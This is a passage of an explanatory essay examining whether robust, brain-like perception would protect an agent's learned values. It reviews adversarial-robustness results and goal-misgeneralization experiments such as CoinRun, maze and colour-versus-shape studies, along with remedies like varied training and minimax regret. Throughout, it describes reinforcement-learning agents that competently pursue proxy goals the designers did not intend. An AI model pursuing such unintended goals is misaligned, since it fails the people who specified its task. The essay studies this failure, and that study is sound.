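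The evidence on subtler changes is mixed. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that perturbations designed to fool networks also bias people's choices. But Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people agreed only weakly with networks about adversarial images, and that agreement fell to near chance once the researchers controlled for factors such as the answer options.

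People have a great advantage in all these comparisons because nobody can compute an attack on a particular person's brain. Gaziv and colleagues tried to make the comparison fair by computing the attack on a sibling of the adversarially trained network they were testing, and found that people still needed about twice as large a perturbation for the same disruption. Direct attacks can reveal much more weakness. Each of the four classifiers that Reznik and colleagues studied agreed with people about half the time on images made to have it disagree with another classifier, but 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on images made for other pairs. Human vision may have similar weaknesses that experimenters have no way to target.

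People are still much harder to fool than an ordinary network. But it no longer seems safe to assume that a faithful copy of the primate visual system would resist attacks better than existing adversarially trained networks. Guo's results suggest that a copy of its individual neurons would be no more resistant than those networks.

### Where models stand now

The strongest defences against attack today come from adversarial training, not from imitating the brain. Reznik and colleagues list the ImageNet accuracy of four leading adversarially trained classifiers. The best, a large transformer called Swin-L, labels 79.7% of clean images correctly, and 62.3% when AutoAttack can change each pixel by up to 4/255. This limit is four times the largest per-pixel change in the VOneNet tests, where the network with a simulated V1 averaged 51.1%.

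More computing power improves robustness, but slowly. Networks label nearly all clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but the best accuracy under attack was 71% until Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to 74%. They also trained networks of many sizes on varying amounts of data and extrapolated the trend, in which accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance with existing methods would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

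Ordinary networks, with no special defence, have also become harder to fool. Feng, Linsley and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, found that the smallest perturbation that changes a network's answer has grown as networks have improved on ImageNet. Meanwhile, the perturbations that succeed have less and less to do with the parts of an image that people rely on. The abstract of *Scaling Laws vs. Neural Laws*, a 2026 plenary talk at the computer vision conference CVPR, describes a similar trend, in which models match human accuracy by very different visual strategies and the difference widens with scale. According to the review *What do visual neural networks learn* (2025), networks have learned fairly low-level cues that work extremely well on internet images but fail on many other images that people find easy. Such networks can even tolerate shuffling of an image's patches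 that leaves people unable to recognise it.

Making networks more human-like can still make them more robust. Feng and colleagues found that harmonization, which trains a network to use the same parts of an image as people do, made networks more tolerant of attacks without reducing their accuracy on ImageNet. The Decoder reported that AligNet models, which researchers had trained to match human perception, gained up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that networks tend to get wrong. However, both methods copy human judgements, not the brain's wiring or learning rule.

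Greater robustness also does not automatically make a model's categories more human-like. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust classifiers, and those with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people more often.

The first premise, that brain-like systems see robustly, therefore holds only in a limited sense. Adding a brain-like component can make a network more robust, mainly against weak attacks, but ordinary networks with adversarial training do better. The second premise, that resemblance to the brain causes the robustness, has some support from the VOneNet and IT experiments. But VOneNet's robustness came largely from noise combined with suitable filters, and an engineer could have added both without knowing any neuroscience.

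### Which causes could also protect values

The evidence supports several causes of robust vision, and they differ in how they could affect an agent's goals. The corridor with the coin on square 5 helps show these differences. One agent learned to approach the coin and another learned to approach square 5, and nothing in training distinguished them.

Training with noise teaches a network to give the same answer when its input varies slightly. An agent trained with noisy vision might be less easily distracted by irrelevant details. But both agents in the corridor would still have collected every reward, so training would still not have favored one goal over the other.

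Filtering removes information that could mislead the system. If the designers had stopped the encoder from representing the number of each square, no agent could have learned to value square 5 itself. But they would have needed to know beforehand that position was the wrong thing to value, and a habit of always going right would still have fitted the training. V1's filters suit images because evolution and experience adapted them to the visual world, but there is no comparable list of features that good values should not depend on.

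Greater scale lets a model fit its training data more closely and handle more situations competently, but it does not determine which of two goals the model learns when both fit the data equally well. The vision results give some reason for caution here, since larger networks have become more accurate while relying on features less like those humans use.

Varied training data has a much more direct counterpart. *Ecological Vision Hypothesis* (Jang, 2026) proposes that human vision is robust because people constantly learn from blurred, noisy and partly hidden objects, and that networks trained under similar conditions should become more robust too. Blur, for example, may teach a viewer to rely on overall shape instead of local texture. The equivalent in the corridor is moving the coin during training. An agent that heads for square 5 then loses reward, which removes the ambiguity. This works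 only for differences that designers think to vary or the environment happens to supply.

Adversarial training goes further by searching for the cases that a system gets wrong. Designers could likewise search for situations in which an agent pursues the wrong goal and train it on those. But these situations would have no original label to train on, unlike most perturbed images, which keep the label of the image they were made from.

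The most plausible ways to protect values as well as vision are therefore varied data and a deliberate search for failures, neither of which requires a brain-like model.

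## Recognising a goal object and pursuing it are different abilities

Goal misgeneralization tests the fourth premise, which is that whatever protects a system's perception also protects its learned values. If the premise holds, agents that recognise the right goal more reliably should also pursue it more reliably.

### Losing the goal without losing the ability

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues describe an agent that can fail in either way. It moves through a simulated world full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changes from game to game. In training it often has a partner that knows the order, and it learns to follow that partner.

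When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of capability. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it navigated the obstacles skilfully but followed the partner from one penalty to the next, scoring far worse than a random policy. Its input included its past rewards, so it had information showing that something was wrong.

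A more robust visual system might help with the upside-down view, but it would not help with the misleading partner, because the agent had no trouble seeing where the partner went.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the failure for agents trained on a reward $R$. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little of $R$ in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward, $R'$. To decide whether an agent is pursuing a goal at all, they compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that it takes:

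$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The left expression is the probability of the path if the agent is pursuing a goal, averaged over possible goals. The right expression is the probability of the same path if the agent is a device that follows a fixed rule $d$ from observations to actions, averaged over possible rules. The weights $\eta$ are the prior plausibility of each goal or rule. Goal misgeneralization requires low reward and, on average, a higher probability on the left than on the right.

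The researchers tested this on simulated paths through a grid. For paths that led efficiently to the goal's former location, they calculated a 99.99% probability that the agent was goal-directed. For paths that imitated a policy that had memorised one route and could not navigate outside it, the probability was about 7%. This calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for video games they mostly judge by how the agent behaves.

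Shah and colleagues' definition applies to any learning system but excludes models that were incapable of the intended goal. They count a model as capable of a task if a little extra tuning would make it do the task well. So an agent that overlooks a moved coin could still count as capable of collecting it, if a little more training would fix the problem. Neither definition requires the agent to have recognised the coin as it ran past.

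Langosco and colleagues also list two conditions that they consider necessary for goal misgeneralization. There has to be a proxy that accompanies the intended goal in training and separates from it later. Training also has to be varied enough to give the agent robust capabilities, since an agent without them would just flounder. Robust perception is one of those capabilities, so on this account it helps to make goal misgeneralization possible, which is a problem for the fourth premise.

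### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, nothing else earned any, and the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents learned to reach it reliably.

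The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In separate runs, the researchers varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. A share of just 2% made agents go for the coin much more often in the test, and larger shares helped further.

The researchers examined the agent's two parts to find out what it had learned. The actor chooses the moves. The critic is the agent's value function, and training uses its estimates to improve the actor. The researchers showed the critic 950 images from different stages of a level, some with a coin and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

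They also mapped which pixels most affected the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, though they concede the coin may have had some influence.

The actor had learned something different from the critic. The researchers changed the end wall so that the agent could walk through it. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. An actor that followed the critic's highest estimates would have stopped there or come back, but in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right.

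The designers wanted the agent to get the coin, but the critic assigned high value to being at the wall, and the actor moved right. The actor and critic share the network that processes the image, so one encoder supported two different wrong goals. This is direct evidence that an encoder does not determine what a system built on it will favour.

Researchers disagree slightly about whether the coin influenced the agent at all. Langosco and colleagues found that agents missed it somewhat less often than they would have missed an invisible coin. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's score. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested their own agent on 50,000 levels, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a crude policy that only moved and jumped to the right. They think the agent may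 have done better because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in full view behind it.

### Why perfect recognition leaves the goal open

A small calculation shows how an agent with perfect vision, like those in the corridor, comes to favour one goal or another. Suppose it predicts reward from two features. Let $c$ be 1 when it is at a coin and 0 otherwise, and let $w$ be 1 when it is at the end wall and 0 otherwise. Its prediction is

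$$\hat r = a\,c + b\,w,$$

where training sets the weights $a$ and $b$. In training, the coin and the wall always occur together and the reward there is 10, so the only requirement is that $a+b=10$. Any such pair fits the data perfectly, but the pairs differ about what happens when the coin and the wall are apart:

| Weight on coin ($a$) | Weight on wall ($b$) | Prediction for both together | Prediction for coin alone | Prediction for wall alone |
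|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Which pair the agent learns depends on the training method. One common method chooses the pair with the lowest $a^2+b^2$. Substituting $b=10-a$ gives $a^2+(10-a)^2$, which is lowest when $a=5$. Simple gradient training that starts with both weights at zero gives the same answer. The two features are equal in every example, so each correction changes both weights by the same amount until each reaches 5. The agent is then indifferent between a coin with no wall and a wall with no coin.

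If the images are noisy but the agent's encoder is robust enough to detect every coin and wall, each image still yields $c=1$ and $w=1$, and so the same equation, $a+b=10$. Even a million noisy copies would leave one equation with two unknowns. Two new examples would determine both unknowns. A coin without a wall, with a reward of 10, fixes $a$ at 10, and a wall without a coin, with a reward of 0, fixes $b$ at 0.

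Invariance to noise, or to anything else irrelevant to both goals, therefore cannot determine which goal the agent learns. Filtering the end wall from the agent's view would, but the agent needs to see walls to play the game.

Shah and colleagues give a similar example that doesn't involve perception. An assistant learns to book flights by finding weights that explain a customer's past choices. It receives the exact cost of each flight, the number of stops, and whether the flight is at night. The customer, Alice, dislikes all three, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. In the training examples she chooses non-stop flights over flights with a stop, and weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain those choices just as well. An assistant with the second set of weights acts as if Alice enjoyed paying more and flying at night, so when it is given a new list of flights, it books the worst one for her.

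### Did the agent see the coin?

The CoinRun agent may not have seen as well as the imaginary agent in the calculation. Langosco and colleagues write that an agent trained on a fixed coin "might not recognize the coin" when it is elsewhere. Since the coin was always beside the wall, the network could earn full reward without learning to detect the coin separately from the wall. If so, the failure was partly perceptual, and better vision might have helped.

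The best evidence for this reading comes from Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They let a standard CoinRun agent call on an expert agent that had trained with the coin in random places. When the standard agent called the expert whenever it was uncertain what to do, it mostly did so at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. It rarely called when it reached the coin, even though the change from training was that the coin was now in the middle of the level.

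Trinh and colleagues then trained two helpers to decide, at each moment, whether the standard agent or the expert should act. One helper saw the game and called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the standard agent's internal activity and called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% of the time without one. This second helper seemed to respond to ledges, where coins often lay. The researchers conclude that the standard agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

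That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. Both helpers scored very well, so watching for ledges was a good enough strategy, and a helper that can succeed without information about the coin is unlikely to use that information. Also, the internal activity came from the network's second-to-last layer, close to the choice of action. Earlier layers may have detected the coin and later ones discarded that information, in which case the agent recognised the coin but did not pursue it.

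Evidence from a maze game supports the opposite conclusion. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also describes agents that learned to find cheese near the top right-hand corner of a maze and then went to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined one of these networks and found several groups of units that track the cheese's location. The network therefore registered the cheese but still often headed for the corner. However, the cheese's position had varied within a region of 25 squares during this network's training, so tracking it was useful. In CoinRun, tracking the coin separately from the wall had no advantage, so the maze result does not show that the CoinRun agent tracked the coin separately.

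Poor recognition is an even less likely explanation in a simpler game from Shah and colleagues. The agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it, and it can pick up shields for protection. One agent trained in 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always around. In 200-step games, it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It had gathered both in training, but only apples had earned it points. Its mistake was to keep prioritising shields after the monsters were gone.

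In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) removed most of the difficulty of seeing by giving agents each maze as a grid of yes-or-no values instead of a picture. Agents with ordinary training still went to the corner if the cheese had rarely been anywhere else. Blurred or mistaken vision is therefore an unlikely cause, although a network can also learn to disregard a clear input.

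The published experiments show that agents can competently pursue the wrong goal, and that at least one network did so while tracking the right object. They do not show how much of the CoinRun failure was perceptual.

The fourth premise is doubtful either way. If the CoinRun agent did overlook the coin, it did so because nothing in training rewarded it for telling the coin from the wall. Resistance to noise or adversarial perturbations would not have changed that. If the designers had instead supplied a ready-made encoder that detects coins anywhere, the agent would have been in the same position as the imaginary agent, able to see both objects but with nothing in its training to establish which one mattered.

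### Remedies that do not depend on better vision

Varied training would have separated the two goals in the corridor, and it can also work in video games. In the CoinRun experiments by Shah and colleagues, agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found it anywhere in the level. Training their shield-collecting agent in games of 100 steps, which included stretches without monsters, also corrected its behaviour.

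The amount of variety needed to teach the right goal differs from game to game. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels made a large difference. But when Langosco and colleagues spread the cheese over a gradually larger region near the corner of the maze, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In two of the three games Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, about 1% was enough. Variety may also have a drawback if it favours agents that seek reward itself.

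Rare exceptions have little effect because ordinary training maximises average reward. Suppose the best possible score in each level is 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in one level out of 100. A mouse that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may well leave that mouse unchanged. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that an agent pursuing the proxy can still count as approximately optimal when the share of levels that separate the two goals is no larger than the shortfall from the best possible average that training allows.

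They propose to train against the worst case instead. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is the difference between the best achievable score there and the policy's own:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

Here $V$ is the expected score according to the true goal. Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\theta}G(\pi;\theta).$$

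In practice, an adversary looks for levels where the agent falls far short of the best possible score, and the agent trains on them. A mouse that always runs to the corner has a regret of nearly 1 on levels where the cheese is far from the corner but easy to reach, so the adversary should favour those levels.

The adversary can choose any level the agent might meet later, so the agent's average regret after training cannot exceed its worst-case regret. The policy can see which level it is in, so in principle one policy could play every level perfectly, with no regret. If training brings worst-case regret to within 0.01 of zero, average regret will be at most 0.01 on any mixture of these levels.

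Real adversaries are less thorough, but they still helped. The methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested store levels with high estimated regret and train on them more often. In the game with cheese in the corner, all of these methods led agents to pursue the right goal when only 1% of levels distinguished the two goals. The strongest method also edited stored levels to make new ones and had access to the best possible score in each level. It succeeded in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

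Outside such games, the best possible score is usually unknown, and estimates of it can be badly wrong. In one game, the agent collects keys and earns reward by opening chests, and the wrong goal is to collect keys for their own sake. The same editing method did worse than ordinary training in this game when it had to estimate regret from the highest score seen so far. Agents seldom scored well by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimates made poor play look close to the best possible. The approach also needs a reward that is correct even in strange levels, and a way to train in them.

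A person can also choose between the possible goals directly. Armstrong and colleagues ran their company's proprietary algorithm, without any reward, on images from 50 levels with moved coins. It produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. The method then calls for a person to look at a typical picture for each and choose between them. With the coin chosen, the agent trained further on the new levels and got the coin 71.70% of the time, up from 59.13%. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, reached 65.42%. The extra training may also have taught the agents to notice moved coins, so the improvement doesn't show whether the original fault was in perception.

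One further remedy does come from the brain, though not from its visual system. Some agents plan by imagining a state of the world and working out how to reach it, and they sometimes imagine states that are impossible. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, takes as a model the way people form an intention and then reject it if they realise that it can't be carried out. The agent gets an evaluator that learns how many steps it would take to get from the current state $s$ to a target $g$:

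$$D(s,g)\leftarrow 1+D(s',g).$$

The next state is $s'$, and $D(s',g)$ is zero if $s'$ is the target and infinite if the game ends at $s'$ without reaching the target. For targets that the agent can never reach, the estimate keeps growing, and the agent learns to reject them. The evaluator also trains on targets that the agent imagined, because the agent's experience would never include impossible ones.

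*Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea in a game where the player needs a sword and a shield to defeat a monster. The player cannot put either down, so once it has the sword, it can't reach any state without the sword. About 3% of one agent's imagined targets were impossible from the start, and about 5% were real states it could no longer reach. With the evaluator, the agent based fewer plans on such targets and did better on new tasks, including harder ones than it had trained on.

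Zhao argues that the evaluator also reduces goal misgeneralization, because it makes the planner less likely to favour a bad target. But it can do this only when the bad target is unreachable. The end wall in CoinRun is easy to reach, so this kind of evaluator would accept it as a target.

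## How representations affect which values are learned

In the calculation with the coin and the wall, the encoder detected both objects perfectly and represented them equally strongly. Real encoders make some features prominent and others faint, and they lose some altogether. This matters because a value function receives only the encoder's representation of a situation. If $\phi(x)$ is the representation of situation $x$, then

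$$V(x)=v(\phi(x)),$$

where $v$ is the part that learns from reward. An agent cannot value two situations differently if its encoder represents them identically. And since networks usually give similar outputs for similar inputs, whatever an agent learns about one situation tends to spread to others that its encoder treats as similar.

The encoder therefore affects how a value extends to new cases, which is the strongest reason to think that perception matters for values. But the fourth premise also requires that more robust encoders extend values as the designers intended.

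### Colour or shape

*CoinRun* agents confused an object with a place. An experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* removed location as a clue by training agents to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. The test mazes instead contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agents had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which the route to the gem ran through the line. Colour and shape had always occurred together in training, so the reward had not favoured either.

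Colour may have won because it is already there in the pixels, while a network has to learn to detect shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* and first found a problem with the images. The game shrank each picture from 512 to 64 pixels across before passing it to the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased lines about half the time and gems about 20% of the time. In many trials, the agent may therefore have gone to the gem because it was the only object in view. The researchers built a simpler game with small mazes, pure colours and objects that stayed visible, and the first agent they trained still preferred the gem.

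They then trained over 1,000 agents and found that much of the preference came from how computers store colour. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both, and training rewards all of these equally. On a black background, a red line does not show up in the green grid, but a yellow gem does. An agent that relies on the green grid will therefore go to the gem, which looks like a preference for colour over shape.

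The researchers checked this explanation by measuring how strongly each agent preferred a green line to a red one, which indicates the grid it relies on. The strength of this preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly the agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

The random seed alone could change an agent's preference. A seed is the number that sets a network's initial connections and, in this case, which mazes it trains on. Among 100 agents that had the same architecture, learning rule and reward and differed only in their seeds, many preferred a green line to a yellow gem, while others preferred the gem. The designers could not have predicted which object an agent would pursue just from knowing that it had a brain-like architecture.

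Colour grids do not fully explain which goals agents prefer. Another 100 agents were trained to reach a red line, which on a black background is visible only in the red grid, so they could detect it in just one way. When these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split roughly evenly. The researchers had expected no confusion between goals and could not explain the split. Rare preferences also appeared. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well.

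### When the encoder represents one feature more strongly

The imaginary agent that predicts reward from a coin and a wall can show how an encoder selects a goal. As before, $c$ and $w$ indicate the coin and the end wall, which always occur together in training with a reward of 10. Now suppose the encoder represents the wall three times as strongly, so that the learner receives $c$ and $3w$. Its prediction is

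$$\hat r=a\,c+b\,(3w),$$

and training requires $a+3b=10$. The solution with the smallest $a^2+b^2$ is $a=1$ and $b=3$. Gradient training from zero gives the same result, because each correction changes $b$ three times as much as $a$. The agent now predicts a reward of 1 for a coin without a wall and $3\times3=9$ for a wall without a coin. Making the coin the stronger feature reverses the preference.

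| Encoding | $a$ | $b$ | Prediction for both together | Prediction for coin alone | Prediction for wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal strength | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Wall three times as strong | 1 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Coin three times as strong | 3 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 1 |

All three encoders detect every coin and wall and could be equally robust to heavy noise, yet they lead to different goals. A threefold difference in feature strength becomes a ninefold difference in predicted reward, because a feature's strength affects both how fast its weight grows and how much that weight contributes to the prediction.

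*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates these two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how well the feature indicates the right answer, and availability is whatever else makes a model likely to use it. The coin and the wall are equally predictive, but the stronger one is more available. The paper reports that nonlinear models are more biased towards available features than linear ones, and that depth increases this bias. The simple linear calculation could therefore understate the effect in a deep network.

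Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured such strengths in trained agents. Their agents learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and some then trained on another object. Afterwards, the researchers tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair, and recorded which object it reached first. The 108 agents trained without distracting objects had never had to choose between two objects, but their choices were still fairly consistent. Giving each object a single score per agent predicted which object the agent would favour in about 90% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties.

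To predict these preferences from training, Brown and Young modelled an agent's value for an object as the sum of its values for the object's features. If training starts from zero and runs until the goal $g$ has its final value, the value of another object $o$ is

$$V(o)=V(g)\,\frac{o^{\top}Mg}{g^{\top}Mg}.$$

Here $o$ and $g$ list the features of each object, and the table $M$ records how strongly each feature drives learning and how much learning about one feature spills over to another. In the example with the stronger wall, $M$ has 1 for the coin, 9 for the wall and no spillover, so the formula gives the coin a tenth of the total.

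In the fitted model, the strengths were 8.9 for a cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for a diamond. With the spillover included, the formula attributes about 67% of a red cross's value to its shape, but only 44% of a red diamond's. Accordingly, the agent trained on red crosses strongly favoured crosses over red objects, while the one trained on red diamonds strongly favoured red objects and only weakly favoured diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, was the weakest feature.

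Overall, the agents in these mazes favoured shape over colour, the reverse of the earlier result. The objects and networks differed between the two experiments, so neither shows what neural networks prefer in general. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, although the many combinations of colours and shapes partly make up for that.

Earlier training also affected which values the agent learned. Values from the first stage often survived the second, even when the new goal lacked the feature the agent had learned to value. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value it more and learned less about the new feature. Brown and Young compare their model with a model of animal learning that predicts overshadowing, in which a strong cue captures most of the learning when it appears with a weaker one.

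Hoak and colleagues found that vision models that judge objects by shape tend to be more robust. If the designers replaced the maze agent's encoder with a robust, brain-like one, the agent might now choose the red line over the yellow gem. That choice would be right if the designers wanted lines and wrong if they wanted yellow things, but the encoder would be equally robust either way.

A better argument for human-like encoders is that designers are people, so the goals they intend usually involve categories that people find natural. An encoder that represents those categories strongly should make the intended goal easier to learn. This argument depends on the encoder's representations resembling human ones, and it would apply even if the encoder were no more robust than others.

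### Learning human values from human-like representations

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested a version of this argument with text instead of images. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a storekeeper or paying for a cup of coffee. For each of ten values, including morality, honesty, fairness and loyalty, 20 people rated the actions from 0 to 100. Other people rated the similarity of pairs of actions.

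The agent's representation was a table of similarities between actions, called a kernel. The researchers made one kernel from each of 20 language models and measured representational alignment as the correlation between the model's similarities and people's. The kernel stayed fixed, so the agent could learn only which actions people rated highly.

In the first phase, the agent had 1,000 turns to learn about 25 of the actions. On each turn it chose one action from a random selection and received a reward close to the action's human rating. In the second phase, it chose among the other 25 actions with no further learning, so its choices depended on how well its values generalized.

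The agent estimates the scores of new actions from those it knows:

$$\hat y_{\text{new}}=K_*^{\top}K^{-1}y.$$

The vector $y$ contains the known scores, $K$ contains the similarities among the known actions, and $K_*$ contains the similarities between known and new actions. An action that closely resembles a known one gets a similar score. The inverse of $K$ reduces double counting when several known actions are nearly the same.

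With only two known actions, both equally similar to the new one, the formula becomes

$$\hat y=\frac{c\,(y_0+y_1)}{\sigma^2+k},$$

where $c$ is the covariance, used here as the measure of similarity, between the new action and each known one, $k$ is the covariance between the two known actions, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each. Suppose the known scores are 80 and 60, the variance is 1 and $k$ is 0.5. If the encoder gives $c=0.6$, the prediction is $0.6\times140/1.5=56$. If it gives $c=0.3$, the prediction is 28. The study counts any action rated below 50 as bad, so two agents with the same lessons would disagree about whether the new action was acceptable.

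That disagreement also depends on where the scale starts. The formula pulls the scores of unfamiliar actions towards zero, which on this scale means highly immoral. If the agents measured scores from the midpoint of 50, the same similarities would give 66 and 58, and both agents would accept the action. An agent's caution about unfamiliar actions can therefore come from a modelling choice unrelated to its encoder.

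Errors about how a new action relates to the known ones do the most harm. Lowering $c$ by 0.3 cuts the original prediction from 56 to 28. Lowering $k$ by 0.3 instead raises it from 56 to 70, half as large a change. Wynn and colleagues derived this difference for the general case and found the same pattern in their experiment.

The table gives the correlation between a model's representational alignment and the average score of the actions its agent chose. The last column measures alignment using only similarities between learned and held-out actions.

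| Value | While learning | Held-out actions | Held-out actions, alignment between the two sets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Social status | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
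| Enjoyability | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 | −0.06 |

For nine of the ten values, agents with more human-like representations did better on actions they had never tried. For the tenth, difficulty, Wynn and colleagues describe the effect as not statistically significant, although the correlation in their appendix is −0.24. They suspect that what counts as difficult varies too much from person to person.

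The correlations warrant some caution because they come from only 20 models, and even the most human-like had an alignment of 0.40. The paper reports nearly all of the results as highly significant, including a correlation of 0.08, which could be highly significant only if repeated runs of the same model count as separate data. A further experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. Gradually blending each embedding model's similarities with the human ones improved every model's performance.

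More human-like agents did not always choose fewer bad actions while learning, and they chose slightly more for morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty. Wynn and colleagues found that the extra bad actions scored just below 50, and that these agents chose far fewer of the worst actions.

Wynn and colleagues also tested whether human similarity judgments would help an agent learn a reward unrelated to morality. In this control, the reward was the number of characters in an action's description, and a second kernel measured how similar the descriptions were in length. During learning, the agent with the length kernel averaged 80.4, and the agent with the human kernel averaged 70.2. But on held-out actions, the human kernel did slightly better, scoring 48.3 against 44.3. The researchers attribute this to a few unlucky choices of held-out actions, and report that the length kernel usually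 did as well or better in further runs. When the reward was morality, the human kernel did much better on held-out actions, scoring 71.3 against the length kernel's 51.6.

### Do the similarity judgments already contain the values?

The length kernel helped with length because it consisted of differences in length. The human kernel may have helped with morality for a similar reason. The survey asked people how similar two actions were, without saying in what respect. Someone might rate stealing a quarter and refusing to pay a taxi driver as similar because both involve money, or because both are wrong. If moral judgments influenced the ratings, the agent's representation already contained some of the moral information it was supposed to learn.

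In the simulations that preceded the human study, the kernel contained the values by design, because the researchers calculated the similarities from the moral scores themselves. They then corrupted some of the scores to make a less aligned agent. These simulations show only that the method works when the kernel contains the values.

The human results are harder to interpret. One set of similarity judgments helped with nine values. It may have captured something broader than morality, but a general sense of good and bad could explain most of the benefit, because people who rate an action as moral will often also rate it as fair, honest and compassionate. Difficulty, the exception, has less to do with good and bad. Researchers could test this explanation by removing from the human kernel whatever differences in moral ratings would predict, and measuring how much of the advantage remains.

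If the judgments contain moral information, the method could still be useful, since people can supply such ratings. But the result would then be evidence about the benefits of giving an agent human moral knowledge, much more than about human-like perception. A vision model trained to match people's judgments about photographs of dogs and chairs would not acquire that knowledge.

The representation also does not specify which end of the scale is good. If scores are measured from the midpoint and the trainers reverse all of them, so that cruelty earns the scores kindness used to earn, the formula reverses all its predictions. The agent would then extend cruel values to new actions just as accurately as it had extended kind ones. A human-like representation makes it easier to learn from people's feedback, but the values still have to come from that feedback.

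When Wynn and colleagues had nine language models choose the actions directly, most averaged less than one immoral choice per run. That left little room for improvement, and the correlation between alignment and reward fell to 0.10. The models had probably learned a great deal about human moral preferences in earlier training.

### Knowing how someone else sees a problem

Systems can also learn values by watching what people do. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) describes how people simplify a problem before solving it, and how an observer who overlooks the simplification can misjudge what they want. Suppose a woman walks the long way round a park because she has not considered a gap in the fence. An observer who sees the gap and assumes she considered it will conclude that she likes long walks.

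The paper proposes a joint model, in which the observer infers both the person's simplification and their aims. It shows that ignoring simplifications can lead to seriously mistaken estimates of reward. In an experiment, human participants took simplifications into account, and their inferences about rewards were much closer to those of the joint model.

Better vision would not remove this problem and could make it worse. An observer that notices all the gaps in a fence has more opportunities to wrongly assume that the person it is watching noticed them too. It needs an accurate model of how that person represents the situation, even where its own representation is better.

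### Values inherited from pretraining

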